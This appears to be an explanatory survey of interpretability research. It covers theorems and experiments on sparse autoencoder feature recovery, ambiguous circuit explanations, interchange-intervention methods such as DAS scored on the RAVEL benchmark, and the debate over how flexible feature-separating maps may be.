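Peng and colleagues argue that unstable and splitting features are compatible with a single correct set. They postulate a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model has d atomic features with fixed directions, and every activation vector is a sum of at most k of these directions with non-negative coefficients. The directions must also be separated enough that no combination of up to 2k of them comes close to cancelling out.

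Their first theorem compares this atomic dictionary with any other that describes all the activations exactly and whose directions are separated well enough for its own sparsity. If the feature values vary enough, no such dictionary can describe the activations with fewer than k active entries per input. Any such dictionary with the same size and sparsity as the atomic one must be the atomic dictionary in a different order. Any with fewer than d entries must use at least 2k of them on some input.

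The first step of the proof repeats the argument from intersecting planes with k-dimensional subspaces. The harder step concerns smaller dictionaries. It links each atomic direction to the entries in the competing dictionary needed to build it. If the competing dictionary always uses fewer than 2k entries, a counting argument shows that each atomic direction can have a linked entry of its own. The competing dictionary then has at least d entries, so it can't be smaller. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published computer-checked proofs.

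The theorem doesn't apply to the example of colours and shapes because the example's values don't vary enough. Red and blue never occur together, and if every active feature has the value 1, "blue" and "square" always appear in the same proportion. A dictionary of the nine combinations can therefore use one entry where a dictionary of the six simple features uses two. Whether a real network has atomic features in this sense depends partly on how freely its features combine. The formal condition is also an idealisation, since no finite set of inputs satisfies it when k is at least 2.

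Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the number of features and reconstruct only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the n most common. A dictionary with n entries, at most k of them active, recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(n)

for a constant C, provided that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and that no feature depends too strongly on another. As n grows, T(n) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more of the most common features.

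The theorem guarantees recovery of only a small number of features. If the probability of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², that number grows as the square root of n, so for a dictionary with 4,096 entries it is 64 times an unknown constant. Simulated SAEs recovered many more. The theorem also assumes that k is known and doesn't establish whether training reaches a low enough loss.

A third theorem extends the principle to families in which a specific feature implies a general one, but it guarantees only that the dictionary finds when each feature is active, not the feature's direction. It also suggests an explanation for splitting. Suppose a model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one entry for this family will learn a blend that responds to every pet. With two entries it will learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature seems to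 disappear. With three it can represent all three features, so the general one should return.

### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

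If SAEs recover the most common features first, features from small SAEs should persist in larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. When the researchers compared entries by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

SAEs trained on different texts should also share features that are common in both. In pairwise comparisons of SAEs trained on five data sets, they shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Directions found by principal component analysis overlapped less (median 1%, maximum 15%), so similarity between the data sets doesn't explain all of the SAEs' overlap. However, one of the five sets was the full collection from which the others came, so some pairs were not independent.

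The most unusual prediction was about splitting. For word prefixes, places and biological species, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 entries recovered both general and specific features best on average. For some general features, recovery fell and then rose as the SAEs grew. In the smallest Gemini SAE, an entry for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of the examples starting with "ab". The corresponding entry was active on only 24% of them in the SAE with 2,048 entries, and on 95% in the largest SAE.

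This dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active entries as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active entries rather than from too small a dictionary. This could explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 3,072 to 98,304 entries but all averaged between 42 and 44 active entries, so their experiments couldn't show whether general features would return with more active entries.

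The tests support a common set of features, but they don't show that the matching features are atomic. The 0.7 threshold is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and would match either. All the SAEs also used the same TopK design, so a shared bias could produce the same wrong feature at every size.

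About 30% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries didn't persist, and between 41% and 74% of the directions didn't match across training sets. The theory allows for this, since it guarantees recovery only for common features. That limit could also explain why Paulo and Belrose found lower agreement, because a dictionary with 131,000 entries contains many rare features. But the theory could therefore be correct while much of any particular dictionary is wrong. Peng and colleagues describe tests on activations inside language models as a natural next step. The activations at one token may be organised differently from a single vector for a whole text.

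### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if the activations of every neuron are known, there may be more than one explanation of how the network uses them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers wanted to know whether standard tests could identify which method the network used.

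They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they searched for ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that the gates' values were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could play the role of each gate. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which should change the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicts if the match is correct. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of gates to neurons. These assignments divided the activations into simple ranges, and arbitrary nonlinear mappings would allow even more assignments.

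The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

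These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the circuits overlap, and some may differ only in connections that hardly matter. XOR also has just four input combinations, so each explanation is tested on very few cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Language models perform far more tasks, which might narrow the possibilities further, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to find out.

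Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. A perfect circuit's neurons are sufficient to compute XOR, but the full network may not rely on them, so two different circuits can both be perfect. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation.

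## Changing one concept without changing the others

An investigator can test for causal entanglement without first determining which set of features is correct, because the test requires only two named concepts and the behaviour tied to each.

### Swapping part of an activation vector

The earlier example of an interchange intervention made the network treat Paris as a city in Asia by swapping in part of an activation vector from a prompt about Tokyo. The Tokyo prompt is the source, the Paris prompt is the base, and h_s and h_b are their activation vectors at the last token of the city's name. After the swap, the later layers run on the edited vector. The network produces the swapped-in values on some input, so the edit is less artificial than adding noise or setting neurons to zero.

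The investigator still has to decide which part to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns a flat subspace to swap. If the rows of a matrix W are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h_b + WᵀW(h_s − h_b)

This vector matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. The investigator chooses k, and gradient descent adjusts W, but not the model's weights, so that the edited model becomes more likely to answer "Asia". Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the model's outputs after the swap.

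Plain DAS is trained only to produce the intended change, so nothing in its loss keeps other attributes out of the subspace. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, with a second loss term that penalises the swap if the model no longer gives Paris's own values for the other attributes.

### Cause and isolation scores

The RAVEL benchmark covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It scores each attempt to isolate an attribute in two ways:

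Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute

Iso = share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over all the others

When an intervention is meant to change Paris's continent to Tokyo's, the answer "Asia" counts towards Cause, and the answer "French" for the language counts towards Iso. The overall score is the average of the two. An intervention that does nothing scores about 50, because its Cause is 0 and its Iso is close to 100. An intervention that swaps everything also scores at most about 50.

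The results for Llama2-7B on entities that were absent from the training data were:

| Method | All entity types | Cities: Cause | Cities: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 39.5 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
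| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The SAE did no better overall than an intervention that does nothing. Its best language feature changed the language of only 5.0% of cities and preserved the other attributes in 91.8% of cases. Its country feature changed the country in 70.0% of cases but preserved the other attributes in 40.4%. Reconstruction error also affects every edit made with the SAE, whereas a rotation introduces none.

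Multi-task DAS had the highest score, but on cities it was better than plain DAS at preserving other attributes and worse at changing the target attribute. Its Iso score was 38.5 points higher and its Cause score was 15.9 points lower. The trade-off was largest for language when the cities were familiar and only the prompts were new. In those cases, plain DAS changed the language 54.0% of the time and preserved the other attributes 27.7% of the time, while multi-task DAS changed the language 20.0% of the time and preserved the other attributes 90.3% of the time.

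A low overall score can come from a subspace failing on entities it wasn't trained on, not only from entanglement. Multi-task DAS had an average Cause score of 8.8 on new verbs, compared with 26.8 on familiar ones. Each verb has its own past tense and pronunciation, so a subspace fitted to some verbs may miss what distinguishes another.

### The pairs that stayed together

With plain DAS, nearly every city attribute was entangled with the continent and the time zone. Swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training made most of these side effects small and disentangled language from continent.

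None of the five supervised methods, the last five in the table, separated country from language. Huang and colleagues found the same for latitude and longitude. The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute, while the masks and DAS learn from the effects of swaps.

Separation also depended on the layer. Multi-task DAS found a country feature with a fairly high Cause from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The combined score also peaked at layer 16, so the model seems to separate country from most other attributes as it processes the city's name. The rise in Iso alone would not be enough evidence for this, because Iso could also rise if later layers had stopped reading the city's token and a swap there did nothing.

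The averages can hide a pair of attributes that can't be changed separately. Cities have six attributes, so a subspace that always changed latitude and longitude together but nothing else would have an Iso of 80 and an overall score of 90. The latitude feature that multi-task DAS found had an Iso of 91.4 and gave the intended latitude in only 47.6% of cases. If all its side effects fell on longitude, it changed the answer to 43% of longitude questions. An investigator interested in two particular attributes therefore needs the score for that pair.

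### Correlation in the world

When the city changes, its country and language usually change together. Swapping Tokyo for Paris changes both, so training on the country question alone can't exclude a subspace that also contains the language.

As with probes, the test needs cities that share one attribute but not the other. Vienna and Berlin have the same language but are in different countries. Swapping the language feature from Berlin into Vienna should change nothing, so if the model then places Vienna in Germany, the subspace must also contain the country. The reverse test can use Montreal and Toronto, which share a country but not a language. Swapping the country feature from Toronto into Montreal should leave the model answering "French".

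These pairs are also a fairer test. With Paris and Tokyo, changing only the country requires a city in Japan whose people speak French, a combination that is rare in the training data. The model's later layers might also work out a city's language partly from its country, in which case changing the country would change the language even if the two had separate directions. Huang and colleagues call such side effects ripple effects. The published scores average over all pairs of cities, so they don't show whether the failure persists for Vienna and Berlin.

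But correlation can't be the whole explanation. A city's country usually determines its continent, yet multi-task DAS largely removed the side effects between continent and the other attributes. Latitude and longitude are the least correlated of the pairs Huang and colleagues discuss, but they remained entangled.

### Answers of the same kind

The prompts call for both latitude and longitude as numbers, often in nearly identical lines of structured text. The model might use the same mechanism to recall either coordinate, with the question determining which one it outputs. Changing the information that this mechanism reads would then change both answers.

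The results for continent and time zone give this explanation mixed support. Most time zone answers begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", and plain DAS strongly entangled the two. But multi-task DAS separated them, so similar answers don't make separation impossible. A more direct test would ask whether a city is north or south of the equator, but still ask for its longitude as a number. If latitude and longitude could be changed separately under these questions, the entanglement would lie in how the model produces coordinates rather than in how it stores a location.

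Weak features may also have contributed. At layer 7, linear probes correctly predicted the country for 78% of new cities and the language for 60%, but the exact latitude for only 18% and the exact longitude for 13%. The low accuracy for coordinates is unsurprising, since those probes had more than a hundred possible answers. Still, if a coordinate is hard to locate, it will also be hard to isolate from other concepts.

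### A restricted search

All five methods are limited to one token and layer at a time, and to neurons or flat subspaces. These limits could also explain the failure if the model stores some of the information about the language elsewhere or in another form.

Swapping a subspace can fail even when the features have linear directions. Suppose the width is 2, the country direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (0.6, 0.8). Both features are 0 for the base city and 1 for the source city, so h_b = (0, 0) and h_s = (1.6, 0.8). Later layers compute the country as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and the language as 1.25h₂, which recovers both features exactly.

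Swapping along the country direction gives h′ = (1.6, 0). The language is still 0, but the country is 1.6 instead of 1 because the swap also carried over some of the difference in language. Swapping along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the language direction, gives (0.64, −0.48). The country is now 1, but the language has changed to −0.6. No other single direction gives the correct result, (1, 0), and swapping both dimensions would replace both features.

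An investigator could still make the correct edit by reading the difference in country with the linear readout and adding that amount along the country direction. DAS doesn't allow this, because it uses the same perpendicular directions for reading and writing. It can therefore fail even when a linear decoder separates the two features perfectly. A real model answers in words, so a small error of this kind may not change its answer, but a large overlap could.

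### Later attempts

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the restriction to one token. It used a second transformer, trained to take a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts, and to select which tokens to edit and which subspace to swap. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 across the five entity types, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. For cities, the scores were 82.4 and 66.9.

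These figures can't be compared with the 60.1 on Llama2-7B because the model is newer, the researchers left out some attributes of verbs and occupations, and the test used new prompts about mostly familiar entities.

The choice of token doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement on cities. A symmetric version of HyperDAS, which had to locate the attribute in the same way in both prompts, scored 83.9 on cities. For three-token city names, it mostly chose the last token, where multi-task DAS also intervened. Unlike multi-task DAS, HyperDAS can also build a new subspace for every pair of prompts. Without the attention links that give it access to the target model's activations, its score on cities fell from 82.4 to 76.1.

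This extra freedom makes success harder to interpret. During development, HyperDAS could see which attribute the base prompt asked about, and it learned not to intervene when that wasn't the target attribute. It therefore achieved good isolation without separating the attributes inside the model. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the tokens that revealed the attribute, but they caution that powerful supervised methods can still produce false positives.

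Their results suggest that latitude and longitude remained close together. HyperDAS derives each subspace from a starting matrix R′ and a vector v:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv)

The average vectors for latitude and longitude were very similar. If they were identical and the method chose the same tokens for both, swapping the latitude would be the same operation as swapping the longitude. The paper has no separate score for this pair, so there could be substantial side effects between the two despite the average Iso of 93.9 for cities.

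*MIB* kept only the country, continent and language of cities, so it can't answer the question about coordinates. It searched two positions, the end of the city's name and the end of the prompt. At the best layer, DAS scored 85 for continent, 67 for country and 70 for language on Gemma-2 2B, and 83, 64 and 70 on Llama-3.1 8B.

The benchmark's conclusion that country and language can be separated is stronger than its scores support. Half of the test questions concern the swapped attribute. Suppose the rest are split evenly between the other two attributes, and the two cities always differ in both country and language. Swapping a subspace that always changed country and language together, but never the continent, would then produce correct answers to all of the first half and half of the rest, for a score of 75. The actual scores for country and language are below 75, so they don't show that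 one was changed without the other. The continent scores are above 75, which is better evidence that the continent can be separated.

SAEs did little better on these newer models. In *MIB*, a learned selection of SAE entries scored 56 for country on Gemma-2, compared with 65 for a selection of ordinary neurons. For language, the two scores were almost equal. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at several levels, had the best RAVEL scores. SAEs also did better with more than 400 active entries per input than with the typical 20 to 200. This fits the earlier evidence that too few active entries produce mixed features. Because scores depend on the type of SAE and its settings, a poor score for one SAE is weak evidence about the model.

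### Four concepts in the same sentence

RAVEL's attributes are facts about the world, so an investigator can't easily vary how often they occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) could vary this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* because they generated their sentences from a grammar. Each sentence had four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

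The researchers varied how strongly one pair of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, was correlated by repeating sentences in which both occurred. At each level of correlation, they trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then matched each concept to the SAE entry or probe output that correlated with it most.

Linear probes recovered the concepts best until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, although their scores began to fall once it passed 0.5. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed consistent even at a correlation of 1. Ordinary correlations therefore need not prevent a method from finding the concepts, but some methods handle correlation better than others.

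Correlation with a single entry can't show why an SAE falls short, so Mueller and colleagues also measured how the concepts were distributed over the dictionary. Disentanglement is high if each entry helps to predict only one concept, and completeness is high if a single entry is enough to predict a concept. The SAEs had high disentanglement, because most entries were specific to one concept, but low completeness, because each concept was spread over many entries. A probe generally needed about ten entries to reach its full accuracy.

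These results suggest that changing an entry should affect only its own concept, though perhaps weakly. To test this, the researchers took the best-matching entry for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations, so that only the chosen entry changed. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the effect on every concept. This procedure, called steering, differs from an interchange intervention because the new value need not occur on any real input.

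They scored each entry's selectivity:

selectivity = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of the other concepts|

A selectivity of 1 means the intended change was as large as all the side effects combined. The averages for three kinds of SAE ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the two models, at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Some individual entries scored higher, up to 1.29. A related measure, which compares an entry's effect on its own concept with the effects of other concepts' entries, gave averages between 0.23 and 0.76. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower either score.

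These averages are low, but steering usually changed the target concept most, though several other concepts changed with it. If all eleven concept values count, the sum in the denominator has seven to nine terms, so an entry that affected everything equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.25, the intended effect is about twice as large as the average side effect.

Interactions between features did not cause the side effects. The researchers steered two entries separately, added their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

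Features can affect several concepts without interacting. Suppose steering entry A raises the science score by 3 and the positive-sentiment score by 1, while steering entry B raises them by 0.5 and 2. Steering both raises the scores by 3.5 and 3, as addition predicts, but neither entry is selective. The lack of interaction in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are independent.

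If the effects also scale with the strength of steering, then by the same arithmetic, adding 0.36 of A and subtracting 0.18 of B would raise the science score by about 1 and leave sentiment unchanged. A combination of entries can therefore change one concept alone even when no single entry does. Mueller and colleagues steered only one entry per concept, or two to test for interactions, so their result shows a limit of steering with single SAE entries and leaves open whether the models can change these concepts separately.

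The side effects might also be smaller in normal use, for three reasons. Setting an entry to five times its maximum may push the model into an unusual state. The entry that best detects a concept in the input may differ from the one that best controls the output. And the sentences were far less varied than ordinary text. Still, the experiment shows that features can look disentangled in the activations without being separately controllable.

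### When a successful swap is misleading

Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion in which swapping activations in a subspace changes the output as expected, although the network doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the feature.

Suppose three neurons in a network have activations h = (x, 0, x), where x is a feature, and the network's output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output equals x, all of it from the third neuron. The first neuron also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

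If the base input has x = 0 and the source input has x = 1, swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives the edited vector (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the source's value. The swap works because the first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs and the second neuron passes it to the output. Swapping either neuron alone does not change the output. DAS could find this direction because its loss depends only on the output.

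In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others, including several of DAS's developers, argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The reply weakens the case for rejecting a subspace just because part of it has no effect on later layers. Real networks may well write a feature along more dimensions than they read. But the three-neuron example still shows that a correct output after a swap can't by itself establish where the network normally stores a feature. An investigator can split the subspace into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't. If the part that affects them doesn't vary with the feature on ordinary inputs, the swap has probably activated a pathway that the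 network doesn't normally use.

Testing on new cities and prompts also helps, because a subspace that depends on accidents of the training examples is less likely to work on new ones. It doesn't rule out the illusion, since an unused route could exist for every city.

### What a failed isolation leaves open

A failed intervention proves less than a successful one. To show that no intervention can change the country in a network without also changing the language, an investigator would have to rule out every possibility. If five methods fail, that rules out only the edits those methods could find.

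A single edit at that layer that changed the model's behaviour on country but not on language would refute the claim that the pair is inseparable under the stated conditions. The edit would need a high Cause score for country and a high Iso score for language in particular, on new cities that include pairs such as Montreal and Toronto. The earlier failures would then have been limits of the methods, even if the successful edit used a route that the model doesn't normally use. Claiming that the model itself keeps country and language apart would require the further check for an illusion.

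These successes don't settle the original case, because HyperDAS, *MIB* and *SAEBench* used other models and did not report separate scores for the two difficult pairs. In Llama2-7B, no tested set of neurons or flat subspace at the end of the city's name isolated country from language. Allowing nonlinear maps would extend the search, but a sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that the network doesn't have.

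## How flexible the separating map may be

If no flat subspace isolates a city's country from its language, the investigator can try a curved one by replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible nonlinear function φ. This function turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the country and others for the language. To change the country, the investigator applies φ to the base and source vectors, replaces the base's country numbers with the source's, and applies the inverse of φ to get an activation vector that the later layers can process.

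Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the network's task, some φ aligns the two. An algorithm here is a set of intermediate variables with rules that link them, such as "look up the country, look up the language, then give whichever the prompt asks for". The two are aligned if the network responds to every swap as the algorithm predicts. When φ is this flexible, the existence of a map that separates two concepts shows nothing about how the network represents them.

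### A map that works for every algorithm

The map φ in the proof works like a lookup table. If we number all possible prompts, φ turns the activations for prompt 1 into (1, 1, 1), those for prompt 2 into (2, 2, 2), and so on. We can call the first entry "country" and the second "language", and leave the third unused, but these labels are arbitrary because every entry identifies the whole prompt.

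Suppose prompt 1 asks which country Paris is in, and prompt 2 asks the same about Tokyo. Swapping the country entry gives (2, 1, 1). No unedited prompt produces this list, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation vector the inverse of φ returns for it. The country entry comes from prompt 2 and everything else from prompt 1, so the algorithm's answer is "Japan", and the builder picks any activation vector from which the later layers output "Japan". For (1, 2, 1), which has Tokyo's language entry, the builder picks one that leads to "France". In the proof, the builder fills in the rest of the table the same way and repeats this for each layer that holds a variable.

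The proof needs five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, so the builder can number them. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Otherwise, two prompts would have to share a number.
- In every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for some activation vector. Small changes to that vector don't change the output, so the builder never runs out of vectors. This can fail if the final layer is too narrow to rank some token first, although language models rarely seem to have this problem.
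- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task, because no map can change its answers on unedited inputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second property for the last token in decoder-only transformers, and Sutter and colleagues proved a version for whole layers of randomly initialised ones. This property makes both unrestricted maps and unrestricted probes uninformative.

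Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem resembles an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only takes some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Later accounts tried to avoid this by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect, but the theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough.

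### A two-neuron example

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows what can go wrong even without a lookup table. The task, called hierarchical equality, is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in that the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. Let e₁ be +1 if the objects in the first pair match and −1 if they differ, and define e₂ the same way for the second pair. The correct answer is e₁ × e₂, where +1 means yes.

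The natural algorithm computes e₁ and e₂ separately and then compares them. Suppose a network instead has the activations

h = (e₁, e₁e₂)

and outputs the second neuron. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The map φ(h) = (h₁, h₁h₂) turns these activations into (e₁, e₂), because e₁ × e₁ = 1.

If both pairs match, h is (1, 1) and φ(h) is also (1, 1). Swapping in e₁ = −1 from another input changes φ(h) to (−1, 1). The inverse map multiplies these two numbers to get the second neuron, so it returns h = (−1, −1), and the output becomes −1, as the algorithm predicts. All other swaps also give the predicted output. But it was the map that compared e₁ with e₂. Setting the first neuron to −1 directly would have left the output at 1, and no swap along a single direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs.

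Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives full control over the output. But they don't think every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They used reversible neural networks, whose inverse is easy to compute, for φ and compared them with linear maps (rotations) and with swapping individual neurons. They measured the share of swaps after which the network's output matched the algorithm's.

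The first experiment used three-layer networks with 16 neurons per layer, trained on hierarchical equality. Without swaps, the networks were more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps dropped substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes e₁ and e₂ and for one that computes only e₁. An investigator would normally conclude that the network no longer keeps the equalities separate in that layer. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer.

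None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. Further tests suggested that the reversible network was too small, because the activations seemed to contain the object. This is the only algorithm that fits Geiger and colleagues' statement that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps.

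The other main task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes a sentence such as "Ana and Ben met at the station, and Ben gave a ticket to" with "Ana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. Swapping in the opposite order should make the model choose the other name. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task.

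Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained small models that never learned the task, though less accurately. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

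Models that can't do the task violate the theorem's last assumption, so these results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. Swapping a prompt with itself changes nothing under any map, so an untrained model's wrong answers would remain wrong in that case. When the two prompts differ, the map can supply the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes in another way, but if researchers allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

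### Keeping the map linear

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the features linearly. One such reason is the earlier argument that a single downstream neuron can read such features. Their results for the largest Pythia model also support this, since the linear maps improved as the model learned the task. But they say they can't formalize this intuition. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

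In a version of their paper that cites work from 2026, Geiger and colleagues state that there is "no known example" of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. The candidates that Sutter and colleagues list don't clearly refute this. Onion codes come from small recurrent networks, not large language models. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle and numbers on a helix, but both shapes fit into a flat subspace of a few dimensions. Nonlinear probes recover sentence structure better than linear ones, but that is evidence that the structure can be read from the model, not that the model uses it.

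The lack of examples is still weak evidence that none exist. Geiger and colleagues list successful searches for variables such as sentiment, truthfulness and factual knowledge, but all of them assumed linear coding. Such a search can't find a variable that the network codes in any other way.

With the restriction in place, entanglement is still relative to a reader, in this case a linear one.

### Coordinates that should not matter

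Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the permitted probes instead of choosing them. They start from two language models that give every token the same score on every input. The first computes its scores as Uh from its final activation vector h, and the second computes them as U′h′. If the columns of U′ are linearly independent, a linear decoder can recover h′ from the scores. The scores are themselves a linear function of h, so

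h′ = Ah

for some fixed matrix A. This matrix is invertible if U meets the same condition and the activation vectors span the whole space. If the scores also include constant terms, the relation can include a constant shift, which makes it an affine map.

The models behave identically, so a claim about what they represent should not depend on whether the investigator uses h or h′. Lee and Kondor therefore require that any affine change of coordinates turn a permitted probe into another permitted probe. They also require the probes to be simple, meaning that they form a linear space with a finite number of coefficients. The only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree (apart from the trivial family containing only zero).

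A polynomial of degree 1 is a linear probe. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of neuron activations, and at a width of 4,096 this raises the number of coefficients from 4,097 to about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore use a restricted version with few products. On a task that required comparing tokens, a version with a single product of two linear readings scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes on AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones.

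The same principle would count against limiting separating maps to rotations, as DAS does. In the earlier example, where the country and language directions overlap, the swap's failure depended on the coordinates, because the swap works once a linear map gives each feature its own entry.

However, invariance doesn't determine which degree to allow. In Othello-GPT, the colour of a disc is the product of two linearly readable features, so it is entangled for degree 1 but not for degree 2. But the misleading map in the two-neuron example, φ(h) = (h₁, h₁h₂), also has degree 2.

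The argument has two other limits. The set of MLP probes of a fixed size is also unchanged by affine changes of coordinates, and the theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such probes may need a larger MLP. The derivation of the affine symmetry relies on the linear readout after the final layer. Lee and Kondor expect other parts of a network to have different symmetries, and therefore different permitted probes. In a layer with a privileged basis, for example, reordering the neurons is a symmetry but most rotations are not.

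### Charging for complexity

Investigators could instead allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. Research on probes produced several ways to do this, including control tasks, plots of accuracy against complexity, and description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these settled the debate about probes.

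In the largest Pythia model they tested, maps with one or two layers were not enough at initialisation but were perfect by the end of training. An investigator could therefore report the smallest map that reaches a given accuracy, both for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. A clearly smaller map for the trained network would show that training had made the variable easier to separate.

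The size of that difference still depends on how the investigator measures complexity. The product h₁h₂ is a single term in a polynomial, but a ReLU network needs many neurons to approximate it over a wide range of values. Two investigators with different measures could disagree about which of two maps is more complex.

### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table has no useful entries for prompts that its builder didn't consider. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. Testing only on new sentences with names from the training set would not have revealed this problem, because the maps did generalise to those sentences.

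Geiger and colleagues consider generalisation central to a good explanation. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

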